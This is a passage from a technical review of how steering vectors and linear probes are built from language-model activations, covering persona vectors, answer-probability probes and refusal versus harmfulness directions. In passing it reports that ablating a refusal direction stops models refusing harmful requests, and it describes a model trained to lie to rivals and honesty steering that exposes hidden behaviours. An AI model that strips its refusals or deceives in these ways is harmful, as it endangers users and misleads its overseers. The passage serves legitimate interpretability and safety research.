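The method of building the vector matters too. In Gemma, a difference of means scored 0.767 at the end of the prompt and 0.786 when averaged over the prompt and answer. Principal component analysis of paired differences scored 0.827 and 0.826. With these two methods, which subtract a contrasting example, reading before the answer had no advantage over the average. But the average includes states from both the prompt and the answer, so this result does not show that post-output states alone are as good as pre-output ones.

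Researchers also disagree about which tokens to read before the reply. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) reports that averaging over all input tokens steers more strongly towards a persona than using only the last one. When Ye and colleagues used a difference of means on Gemma, the two methods scored about the same for moods and styles (0.954 and 0.934).

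### An instruction or a choice

Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends on what the model is about to do. However, their best texts contain instructions to do it. A vector built from such a text may represent the instruction rather than a decision by the model, and adding it may work much like repeating the instruction.

The texts with examples and no instruction help separate these possibilities. Vectors built from them succeeded 21.4% of the time, barely more than the 19.8% for averaged answers, and in Gemma the two were equal at 28.1%. So in this test, most of the advantage of reading before the target depended on the instruction.

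Two things weaken that conclusion. When a more lenient model, Gemma-3-27B, judged the same outputs, vectors from examples alone scored 78.0% and vectors from averaged answers scored 63.3%, compared with 89.9% for vectors from texts with an instruction. The models may also have failed to infer the task from three examples, in which case there was no choice to read. In the short-answer tasks, where the pattern is easier to infer, examples without an instruction did produce effective vectors.

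A vector can in fact imitate an added instruction exactly, at least within one part of a model. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, consider a single attention head, one of the units that bring in information from other tokens. Suppose the head gives the last prompt token weight w and takes information x from it. An instruction token added after it would have weight w′ and information x′. Together they contribute wx + w′x′ to the head's weighted sum and w + w′ to the total weight by which the head divides. A single token would have the same effect if it had

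weight w + w′ and information (wx + w′x′) / (w + w′)

Zhu and Zhu prove that some vector, added to the last prompt token, makes the head's output match. The proof requires that a change to the token can alter how much attention it receives without altering the information it passes on. It also holds the rest of the model fixed, so it does not show that a vector can replace an instruction throughout a network.

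Zhu and Zhu then added existing steering vectors only over a short span starting at the last prompt token. Across four models and five tasks, steering just the last prompt token often kept much of the effect of steering every token. Panickssery and colleagues added the sycophancy vector throughout the reply, but a vector does not always need to act on every sentence to change the whole reply. It might change the first few words, which then influence the rest. However, Zhu and Zhu also found an effect on the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning, which is harder to attribute to the opening words. An instruction and a decision could both have such a delayed effect.

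### Tail subtraction

Ye and colleagues also asked why answer-based vectors work at all. They took a direction from activations just before the target and ablated it from those vectors. For vectors averaged over the prompt and answer, success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama. For answer-only vectors, it fell by between 0.03 and 0.07. In the toy model of the first section, this would mean that *b*, the mark of the word, overlaps with *a*, the direction of the decision. But the ablated direction and the answer-based vectors both come from texts about the same target, so the overlap could reflect the topic of dogs or a readiness to mention them. About three fifths of the effect of the prompt-plus-answer vectors survived the ablation, so overlap with this direction does not fully explain why they work.

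The activations just before the target contain a good deal of unrelated information, such as the question and the grammar of the unfinished sentence. To measure this, the researchers presented only the last question and the unfinished reply, which they call the tail, without the instruction or examples. The activations at the tail's last token had a cosine similarity to those from the full text of 0.77 in Gemma, 0.55 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

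Tail subtraction removes the common part:

v = average of [h(instruction + examples + tail) − h(tail)]

It improved steering in every model. The table shows success rates for vectors made by averaging.

| Model | No subtraction | Subtracting contrasting examples | Subtracting the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

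With principal component analysis, tail subtraction also did best, but its lead over contrasting examples was smaller, at 0.09 to 0.12.

The final words are identical in the two texts, so the difference comes entirely from the instruction and examples. If D₀ is the model's inclination given only the final words, D is its inclination given the full text, and i is any other trace the instruction and examples leave, then the vector is a(D − D₀) + i. Successful steering does not show how much each term contributes, because either could produce the behaviour. Separating them requires cases where the model received an instruction and did not follow it, or behaved in the desired way without one.

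### Persona vectors from the model's own replies

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, steer character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. They are built by averaging a model's activations over the tokens of a reply, and the experiments above would suggest that these averages are a poor source. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 study reached a different conclusion about source texts, though for only a few traits.

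The replies themselves may explain part of the disagreement. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reuses the persona-vector procedure, which combines each of 20 questions with five instructions that call for a trait and five that call for its opposite. The model writes ten replies to each combination, which gives 1,000 replies for the trait and 1,000 for its opposite. Language models then judge the replies, and the procedure discards any that are incoherent or do not match the instruction.

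The model therefore generates its own words, although under instruction. As the toy model showed for opposed system prompts, such a vector can contain both the decision and a trace of the instruction, even though it comes from states read after the output. In their answer-only texts, by contrast, Ye and colleagues supplied the reply and removed the prompt that had called for it, so anything like a decision would have to arise from reading the words.

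Running the model over a reply a second time does not by itself change this. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes collecting activations from Qwen2.5-7B in teacher-forcing mode and averaging them over each response. If the model wrote the text and the prompt is the same, the second pass reproduces the original activations apart from rounding. The activations change if the experimenter first removes the instruction, as Wang and colleagues did, or uses text from another source.

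Text that a model did not generate also affects its activations. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* measures this effect, which it calls the off-policy gap, by subtracting the activations on the model's own answer from those on a reference answer to the same prompt. A vector that contrasts a forced reply with a natural one could contain this gap along with the intended behaviour. The persona-vector procedure avoids the gap because the model generates both sets of replies.

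Heyman and Vandeputte also ran a model over the same reply with and without the instruction that had produced it. Because the words are identical, their direct contribution to the model's states, bT, cancels out, leaving the effect of the instruction at each token. In a small Llama model told to be sycophantic, this effect was strong at sentence boundaries and at places where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery, but weak at many other tokens.

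If the model settles how to continue at these places, a long reply contains many small choices, and most of its tokens fall between one choice and the next. An average over the reply includes the states that matter but dilutes them with the rest. Consistent with this, letting the steering strength vary from token to token improved the results. At the same level of coherence, an ordinary difference of means gave a trait score of 46.1 out of 100 in the small Llama model. A constant vector trained to reproduce the effect of the instruction scored 79.3, and one whose strength also varied by token scored 91.1.

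Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, looked more directly for a trace of the instruction. For each of ten values, such as tradition and power, they collected replies to real users' questions, both without a system prompt and with one telling the model to prioritise the value. Within each condition, they took the difference in mean activations, over the reply tokens, between replies that expressed the value and replies that did not. Every reply in the instructed condition followed an instruction, so the subtraction cancels the effect of merely having one but keeps any difference between obeying it and not obeying it.

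The instructed and uninstructed vectors partly overlapped, and both changed the values the models expressed. The component found only in the instructed vectors made models more compliant with instructions in general, even in jailbreaking and translation tasks. The component found only in the uninstructed vectors made replies more varied in wording. A vector built from instructed replies can therefore include a general tendency to comply as well as the behaviour itself.

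Some of the gains from tail subtraction could come from a tendency to comply with instructions. The tail contains no instruction, so subtracting it would leave this tendency in the vector. For their other vectors, Ye and colleagues subtracted contrasting examples with neutral instructions, which would remove part of the tendency.

Vectors built from instructed replies still have effects when the original instruction is absent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake and a user asks about it. The system prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Llama-3.3-70B wrote replies under both instructions, and the researchers trained a classifier on the averaged activations to obtain an honesty direction.

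Steering along this direction raised honesty when the model was instructed to deflect. It also restored honesty in a model that had become misaligned through fine-tuning, and doubled the rate at which investigators discovered hidden behaviours in other fine-tuned models. The direction therefore does more than cancel one instruction. It could still contain something like a general instruction to be honest, and these tests do not distinguish that from a choice to be honest.

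The type of text also matters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) built vectors for the same personas from descriptions, dialogue and narration. The cosine similarity between vectors from different types of text was below 0.5 in both models examined. In one of them, Apertus-8B, the vector built from each type of text was the most effective one on prompts of that type. The dialogue vector had an average effect of 18.6 on dialogue and 5.3 on narration, although results varied widely between prompts. Much of what such vectors contain seems to come from the form of the text rather than the trait.

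### A vector read before backtracking

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, sometimes abandon one approach and try another, often marking the change with "Wait" or "But". This backtracking is a useful test because it occurs without an explicit instruction. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies it in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by further training the base model Llama-3.1-8B.

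A reasoning model solved 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. Each steering vector was the average activation at a fixed distance before those places, minus the overall average activation. At layer 10 of 32, the best vectors came from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and worked better than vectors read at the backtracking itself. At that distance, the model is not yet using the activation to choose the word "Wait", so the vector is less likely to capture only the preparation to write that word.

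Ward and colleagues also ran the base model over the same reasoning text and built a vector from its activations. All of this text was forced, since the base model had not written it. The resulting vector still caused backtracking in the reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Forced text can therefore yield an effective pre-output vector if the researcher takes the activations from before the behaviour appears.

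Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The direction already existed in that model, and later training apparently gave it this effect, so it is hard to describe the direction as a decision to backtrack. Ward and colleagues suggest that it represents something more abstract, which the two models use differently.

The direction also predicts backtracking poorly. It was active through much of the reasoning, including places where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. The researchers conclude that it is probably one of several influences. Adding the backtracking vector to the activations made "Wait" more common. Adding random noise did too, but the vector had a clearly larger effect.

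### Reading vectors as words, layer by layer

Billa found that a vector's direct effect on token scores predicted whether it would steer a model towards a one-word answer. Ward and colleagues converted their vectors to token scores in a similar way and averaged the scores for tokens containing "wait" or "but". The layer-10 vector from the base model did not noticeably favour these tokens, although it caused backtracking. Vectors from later layers did favour them but were less effective at causing backtracking.

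Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found the same pattern in vectors that were trained directly, not computed from recorded activations. They kept a model's weights fixed and trained one vector for each of a range of layers, so that the steered model would imitate a version of itself that reinforcement learning had made better at reasoning. These vectors recovered more than 85% of the improvement on most tasks. When the researchers trained vectors at single layers, those in the lower and middle layers worked well, but those near the output did not.

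To see which words a vector favours, they converted it into a probability p for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and computed a normalised entropy:

H = −(1 / log V) × sum of p log p

The normalised entropy H is 1 if every token is equally likely and falls as the probability concentrates on a few. Random directions gave an H of 0.950. Effective vectors from the lower and middle layers gave about the same value, and their most likely tokens were unrelated word fragments and symbols. From around layer 26, H dropped and the most likely tokens increasingly included "Wait", "But", "perhaps" and "Alternatively". Vectors from these layers steered worst.

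Cai and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the poor results near the output than the idea that earlier vectors carry a decision and later ones only its wording. A fixed vector near the output pushes towards "Wait" at every token, although reconsidering is useful only at some of them, and few layers remain to adapt the push to its context. When they let the strength depend on the activation at each token, performance improved at all four late layers they tested. Adding the same number of parameters without this dependence did not produce the gain. The late vectors may therefore have failed partly because they acted at the wrong tokens, even if they promoted useful words.

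A diffuse readout is also weak evidence that an early vector has nothing to do with words, since the readout skips all the later layers. Those layers may turn the vector into a preference for "Wait" before the model picks a token. Something like this must have happened in Ward and colleagues' experiments, because they measured success by how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm". They checked that this count agreed acceptably with human and GPT-4o judgements of backtracking. Patching is needed to find which later components produce the preference, and whether vectors from different sources act through the same ones.

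## Forced candidate answers and the model's own answer probabilities

A forced answer may be one the model was about to give or one it would almost never give. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues argue that this difference explains much of what researchers find when they compare correct answers with wrong ones. They append a candidate answer to a question, record the activation at the answer's last token, and use these activations to build correct-minus-wrong steering vectors and probes. They propose that the resulting directions order answers by how likely the model was to give them, although researchers often say such directions represent correctness or safety.

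The experiments mainly used four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. Most of the questions came from three multiple-choice datasets: ARC-Challenge (science), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety).

### Answer mass and concentration

A model can express one answer in many ways. Several different solutions to a maths problem may all end in 12, for example. The mass of an answer, m, is the total probability of all the continuations that give it. Two answers a and b can then be compared by their log ratio:

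log ratio = log(m(a) / m(b))

The concentration of the answers to a question is the sum of their squared masses:

concentration = m(a)² + m(b)² + …

This equals the chance that two independent replies give the same answer.

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The log ratio is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the concentration is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Swapping the probabilities changes the log ratio to −0.85 but leaves the concentration at 0.58. Concentration therefore measures how unevenly the probability is split between the answers, but not which answer is more likely.

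Under the hypothesis, the activation at the end of the question should reflect concentration, and the activation at the end of an appended answer should reflect that answer's mass relative to the alternatives. In tests of the first claim, probes correctly ranked pairs of new questions by concentration 63% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This activation precedes any output, but a researcher could not tell from concentration alone what the model was going to answer. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that activations can also predict the probability of a specific behaviour in advance, and that the features that predict the behaviour differ from those that detect it once it is in the text.

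Yu and colleagues estimated masses for multiple-choice questions by averaging each option's letter score over different option orders and converting the averages into probabilities. This cancels a general preference for a letter or position, but not effects specific to one answer, such as an option that looks better when it comes first. If such effects distort each averaged score by up to ε, the log ratio can be wrong by up to 2ε. A log ratio of 0.85 is therefore sure to have the right sign only if ε is below about 0.42. Yu and colleagues prove this bound but do not estimate ε for real models.

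### Probes trained where probability and correctness disagree

Models that know a subject usually give more probability to correct answers, so a probe for correctness will tend to work as a probe for probability, and vice versa. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained two correctness probes with the same labelling rule on different questions. In the aligned set, the model gave much more probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one, and in the conflict set it did the reverse. They then tested both probes on the same new questions, taking the option each probe scored highest as its answer.

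As a baseline, the researchers picked the option whose text had the highest average log-probability per token. Aligned probes beat this baseline and conflict probes fell below it in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. A probe that had learned only correctness should have done about equally well with either kind of training. The conflict probes seem to have learned in part that the less likely answer is the right one, which was true of every question they were trained on. A probe that falls below the baseline could still choose right answers more often than chance, since the baseline reached 50% to 65% on ARC-Challenge in a related test, while guessing among four options would give 25%.

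Yu and colleagues also trained probes without any correct answers. For each of 100 questions, they paired the most likely wrong answer with the least likely one and trained the probe to score the likelier one higher. The table shows how often these probes then picked the correct answer to a new question.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, baseline | ARC-Challenge, probe | SafetyBench, baseline | SafetyBench, probe |
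|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% | 55.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 45.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% |

The probes' training data contained no correct answers, so the probes cannot have learned the contrast between correct and wrong. They learned to rank answers by probability mass, and ordered about 80% to 83% of pairs correctly on ARC-Challenge and 69% to 74% on SafetyBench. Since these models tend to give the most mass to the correct answer, a probe that ranks by mass will often pick it.

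But a wrong answer that the model finds likely is usually also plausible. If the model represents how well an answer suits the question, that feature would order the wrong answers, rank the correct answer above them, and help determine the masses. The experiment cannot distinguish such a feature from a direction for mass itself. The baseline is also fairly weak, because it scores each option's text alone, while the masses come from prompts that show the options side by side. Picking the option with the greatest mass would be a stronger baseline.

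### A fixed vector that can favour the wrong answer

The steering vectors depended even more visibly on the source questions. Yu and colleagues built one correct-minus-wrong vector from 80 aligned pairs and another from 80 conflict pairs. In a two-dimensional projection, the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions for both Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B on all three datasets.

This is what the toy model's fit term would produce. If T and D now stand for correct (+1) and wrong (−1) answers, the difference between the two forced answers is 2b + 2c on aligned questions and 2b − 2c on conflict questions. These are nearly opposite only if c is much larger than b, meaning that the fit between the answer and the model's preference has a larger effect than correctness does. The projection may exaggerate how opposed the two vectors are, because it comes from principal component analysis, which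 normally subtracts the overall mean before finding the main directions. Here that mean is 2b, so the projection could omit the part that the two vectors share.

Also as predicted, the activations for the correct and wrong answers lay further apart along the average direction when the log ratio of their probabilities was greater. Pairs with large differences in probability gave longer and more consistent vectors, which steered more strongly, mostly because they were longer. Questions on which the model had a clear preference therefore dominate an ordinary average of the vectors.

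For the steering test, Yu and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B and built the vector only from aligned questions, 100 from BBQ and 300 from SafetyBench. They added it from the word "Answer:" onwards and measured how the log-probability per token of each option changed. On new questions, the vector shifted these log-probabilities in favour of whichever answer had been more likely before steering, whether it was correct or wrong.

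If the vector adds 0.4 to the log ratio of the likelier answer over the other, the log ratio in the earlier example rises from 0.85 to 1.25, and the masses change from 0.7 and 0.3 to about 0.78 and 0.22. The concentration rises from 0.58 to 0.65 whether the likelier answer is right or wrong. If it is wrong, the vector has made the model more likely to give a wrong answer. Such a vector acts more like a lower sampling temperature, which also makes likely answers likelier, than like a push towards correct answers.

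The fit term may explain this. The activation at a forced answer may encode that the answer matches the one the model would have given. Adding this signal before any answer appears does not specify an answer, so it could strengthen whichever one the model already favoured.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes steering differently, as a constant shift in the log-odds of a concept regardless of the input. A vector for correctness should then make the correct answer more likely on every question. The two accounts are compatible if the concept in the Gemma vector is something like "the answer I would expect", because that answer differs between questions.

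### When two labels coincide in the training data

Every source question for the Gemma vector was aligned, so "correct" and "likelier" were the same label and no method could have told them apart. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and uses a simple game to show how misleading it can be. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which a model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore identical on ally trials and opposite on rival trials.

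Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial in the test, then trained a probe for the true bit on ally trials only. On rival trials, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still encoded the true bit, and the first probe had followed the prescribed answer.

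These activations came from just before the answer, not from a forced answer, and the model only had to retain the bit, since the prompt stated it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. Still, the same remedy would suit the answer-basin experiments, because a probe trained on aligned and conflict questions together could not succeed by following probability mass.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, had earlier used statements whose truth and probability do not match. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and log-probability was −0.63 for such negated statements about cities, compared with 0.85 for the versions without "not". It was −0.89 for negated statements about translations from Spanish.

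The researchers wrote all of these statements themselves and read the activations at the full stop. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements was opposite for statements with and without "not", as it would be if the activations tracked probability or the association between a city and its country. In later layers, the two directions became perpendicular and then aligned. This would not happen if the activations tracked only probability, so at least for simple facts, activations on forced text can come to reflect truth as well.

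### What a forced answer retains

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, forced answers by giving 15 models a claim and appending "Yes" in one run and "No" in the other. They then trained probes on the difference between the two final activations. In the toy model, this difference is again 2b + 2cD, a constant plus a term that varies with the model's inclination.

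Gorbett and colleagues found such a constant part. On a set of simple factual statements, it was typically 1.7 times as large as the variation between claims, and 4.2 times as large in one model. A probe cannot use the constant part to tell true claims from false ones, so it has to rely on how the appended word interacts with the claim.

A researcher can learn something about a model's upstream preference by trying several forced answers and seeing which one fits, even though the model chose none of the words. Averaging the individual pairs into one steering vector removes most of this information.

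The fit may involve more than the model's output probabilities. Gorbett and colleagues took the half of the claims on which each model was most confident and compared the probe's AUROC with that of the model's probability of answering "Yes". On TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that people often get wrong, the probes' AUROC was higher by a median of 0.18 or 0.30, depending on how they were trained. On three other datasets, the median difference was between 0.01 and 0.12. The models were confidently wrong on 39% of the TruthfulQA claims, compared with 17% to 26% on the other three, so probes had more errors to correct. But the probes were trained on labelled examples from the same dataset, so they may have picked up regularities in its wording.

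Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) present stronger evidence in *Inside-Out* that these activations contain more than answer mass. They tested three instruction-tuned models on about 1,700 factual questions. For each question, they sampled up to 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. A linear probe scored each answer using the model's activation for the question and answer together. The researchers measured how often the probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, and did the same for three scores based on output probabilities, including the probability of "True" when they asked the model to check the answer.

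The probe beat the best of these scores in every test. The average relative gain was 40%, with 14% in Llama and 57% in Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 samples. When asked which company makes the Volvo B58 bus, Gemma gave the string "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every answer that mentioned BMW.

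Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, pairing the model's top answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. Correctness and probability therefore largely agreed in the training data, much as in the aligned set of Yu and colleagues. If the activations encoded only the probability of each answer, the probe should have learned to rank answers by probability and repeated the model's errors.

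### Probability and commitment

Yu and colleagues found a weaker effect in a chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, than in the base models. The chat model wrote 128 worked solutions to each of a set of maths problems, with no forced text. The aligned probe chose a correct solution for 78.7% of 188 new problems and the conflict probe for 70.7%, a difference of 15 problems. The conflict probe still usually chose correctly, although it was trained on problems where the correct answer appeared in about 26 of the 128 solutions and the leading wrong answer in about 102. The effect could be weaker because the model was trained as an assistant, because the answers were longer, or because the model wrote them itself.

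Yu and colleagues name the fixed list of options as their main limitation. For open-ended questions, researchers have to estimate each answer's probability from a finite number of samples and decide which replies count as the same answer. A refusal, for instance, can take many forms, including a partial answer, and it is not obvious which forms to group together.

Even an exact answer mass might not describe a decision. A model with masses of 0.7 and 0.3 gives the second answer in three replies out of ten, and when the answer is one word, the random draw may determine which answer it gives. The answer-basin probes also don't identify a decision before the model answers. At that point they recover concentration, which does not show which answer the model favors, and they recover the order of the answers only after the experimenter has supplied an answer.

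*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) distinguishes a model's answer probabilities from its commitment to an answer. A model first answered a question and later chose whether to show that answer to a user or say that it did not know. In models that answer without writing out their reasoning, the probability of the chosen option predicted this later choice about as well as it predicted correctness. The models' stated confidence predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, even after Kumaran removed what it shared with the option probabilities.

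The activation just after the answer showed a similar pattern in Gemma 4 31B. A probe on this activation predicted whether the model would stand by its answer with an AUROC of about 0.94, but it predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Adding a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer. The model had chosen these answers itself, so the same position may contain different information after a forced answer. The results still suggest that "fit" could mean readiness to stand by an answer as well as the probability of giving it.

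*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) found that, in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, a probe trained to recognise correct first answers also gave higher scores to wrong answers that the model repeated when asked again. The probe seemed to track whether the model kept an answer rather than whether the answer was correct. This finding is only a correlation, and in four of the other models it disappeared on new questions.

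## Judging a request harmful and refusing it as two separate directions

Arditi and colleagues introduced the best-known refusal vector in 2024 and built it without forced text. According to *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Arditi's team ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, read the activation after the instruction but before any reply, and took the difference of means. Ablating this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

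The model has written nothing at that point, so the vector cannot reflect a forced word. But like the prompt-based directions of Wang and colleagues, it mixes the content of the requests with the model's tendency to refuse them. Researchers often assumed that the refusal direction represented harmfulness, and detected harmful requests by measuring how similar an activation was to that direction.

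In the toy model, let D again be the inclination to refuse (+1) or comply (−1), and let H be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The activation at the end of the prompt is then

h = aD + gH

where g is a direction for harmfulness. If the model refuses every harmful request and accepts every harmless one, the difference of means is 2a + 2g, and more examples of the same kind will not separate the two parts. The model's mistakes can, because D and H disagree when it accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, built their study around such mistakes.

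### Two positions in the prompt

In a chat model's prompt, software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message, such as a marker that closes the user's turn. The activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt can both draw on the complete request.

Zhao and colleagues found that models refused harmful instructions much less often when the added tokens were missing. This suggests that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens, but the models might also have refused less because nothing marked the start of their turn.

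They checked whether the activations for the model's mistakes at both positions looked more like those for harmful requests it refused or those for harmless requests it accepted.

| Where they read the activation | Harmful requests that the model accepted | Harmless requests that the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
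| Last token of the whole prompt | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations group by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but at the end of the prompt they group by what the model is about to do. The researchers also examined the other added tokens and the tokens just before them. The last token of the instruction was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

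In the toy model, the reference groups are refused harmful requests, at a + g, and accepted harmless requests, at −a − g. An accepted harmful request lies at g − a, which is 2|a| from the first group and 2|g| from the second, so it falls nearer the refused harmful requests whenever g is longer than a. Under the same condition, a refused harmless request falls nearer the accepted harmless ones. The grouping therefore shows which component is larger at each position, but the smaller one could still be present.

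Zhao and colleagues themselves raise another objection, that a model might accept a harmful request because it has misjudged the request as harmless. The activation at the end of the prompt would then lie among those for harmless requests even if it tracked only perceived harmfulness. But at the end of the instruction, the activations for these accepted requests still resemble those for harmful ones, so the misjudgement would have to arise after that point.

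The researchers took a difference of means at each position and called the results the harmfulness and refusal directions. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

Finding different directions for harm and refusal at different tokens is weaker evidence for two concepts than it seems, because a network could store one concept along different directions at different tokens. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared such directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. A harm direction read at the instruction had a cosine similarity of 0.16 with a refusal direction read later. Its similarity with a refusal direction read at the same token was 0.977 after the activations were standardised. The examples used to build those last two directions overlapped, so a high similarity was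 almost inevitable. The comparison still shows that two vectors can differ because they were read at different tokens, even when their examples are nearly the same.

The separation between the two directions also depends on depth. Chua and colleagues extracted both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and less similar in the later layers. Panickssery and colleagues found the strongest steering effects at close to this depth in the smaller Llama 2 model. Steering with a "refusal" vector at such a layer may therefore also change the model's representation of harm.

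### The reply-inversion test

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. It might refuse to give a cake recipe because it treats the recipe as dangerous, or because the vector pushes it towards words such as "Sorry". Counting refusals cannot distinguish these cases.

Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the task. Their prompt states what a user wants to make, such as a cake, and then asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model should answer "Certainly" if it could, as with a bomb, and "No" if it couldn't, as with a cake. The correct response to a harmful request is now an affirmative word instead of the usual refusal. Gao and colleagues used the same logic when they reassigned the answer letters.

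| Request in the prompt | Without steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

Steering with the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse a harmless request in ordinary use, but answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request could cause harm. A fixed preference for negative or affirmative words could not produce both effects. The direction's effect therefore follows the meaning when the form of the answer changes, which is one of the four tests set out earlier.

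Adding the refusal direction mostly leaves the answer about the cake at "No", but it changes the correct answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No", which in this task means that the request is harmless. A vector that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction mainly encodes surface signals of refusal and does not reverse the model's judgement of harm.

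### Whether "No" counts as a refusal

In a comment on the researchers' online summary, a reader called jamies questioned how the experiments defined "refusal". In the ordinary steering experiment, it meant a reply containing a stock phrase such as "Sorry". In the inversion test, it meant the answer "No". The reader argued that a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than refused to answer it, so if the refusal direction yields "No" in this test, it has failed to produce a refusal. That would cast doubt on whether the direction controls refusing at all.

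Zhao partly agreed, saying that the direction's name was "mainly a functional description" and that it might work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words directly. Zhao also thought it worth investigating whether models represent the idea of declining to answer or only produce refusal words. Asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", Zhao expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer with something like "No".

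The objection also weakens the cake result. Suppose that adding the refusal direction makes the cake seem more harmful, which raises the log-odds of "Certainly" over "No" by 1. Suppose it also makes the word "No" more likely regardless of its meaning, which lowers them by 3. The net change is −2, so the answer stays "No" even though the judgement has changed. The test shows that the effect on words outweighs any effect on the judgement, but it doesn't show that the judgement is unchanged. Neutral answers, such as letters assigned at random to "harmful" and "harmless", would better isolate the effect on the judgement.

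The harmfulness direction survives this objection better, since it produces "Certainly" in a setting where a general push towards refusal words would produce "No".

Like the letter vectors of Gao and colleagues, the refusal direction seems to capture something close to wording, even though the experimenters forced no words to build it. It is less specific than those vectors because it can produce both an apology and a plain "No". It seems to make a range of negative replies more likely.

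### A partial replication

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the inversion test with a harm direction built from pairs of similarly worded requests. One request might be for help embezzling an employer's funds without getting caught, and the other for help handling the funds honestly and keeping clean records. This matching removes some differences in topic and phrasing. The endings still differ, so a vector read at the last token of the instruction could reflect the final word as well as the harm.

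Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's judgements and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's. But in a stricter test of Llama, which fixed the length of the added vector and compared it with random vectors of the same length, the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". This control matters because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, and when only two answers are possible, some disrupted replies will look like changed judgements.

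Reblitz-Richardson also attributes an earlier failure to the vector's magnitude, since an attempt with the raw difference of means had found no effect. The causal claim now rests on the Qwen model, in which two thirds of the replies did not flip. Zhao and colleagues used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, so the failure on Llama 3.1 does not directly contradict their results, but it leaves uncertain how general the effect is.

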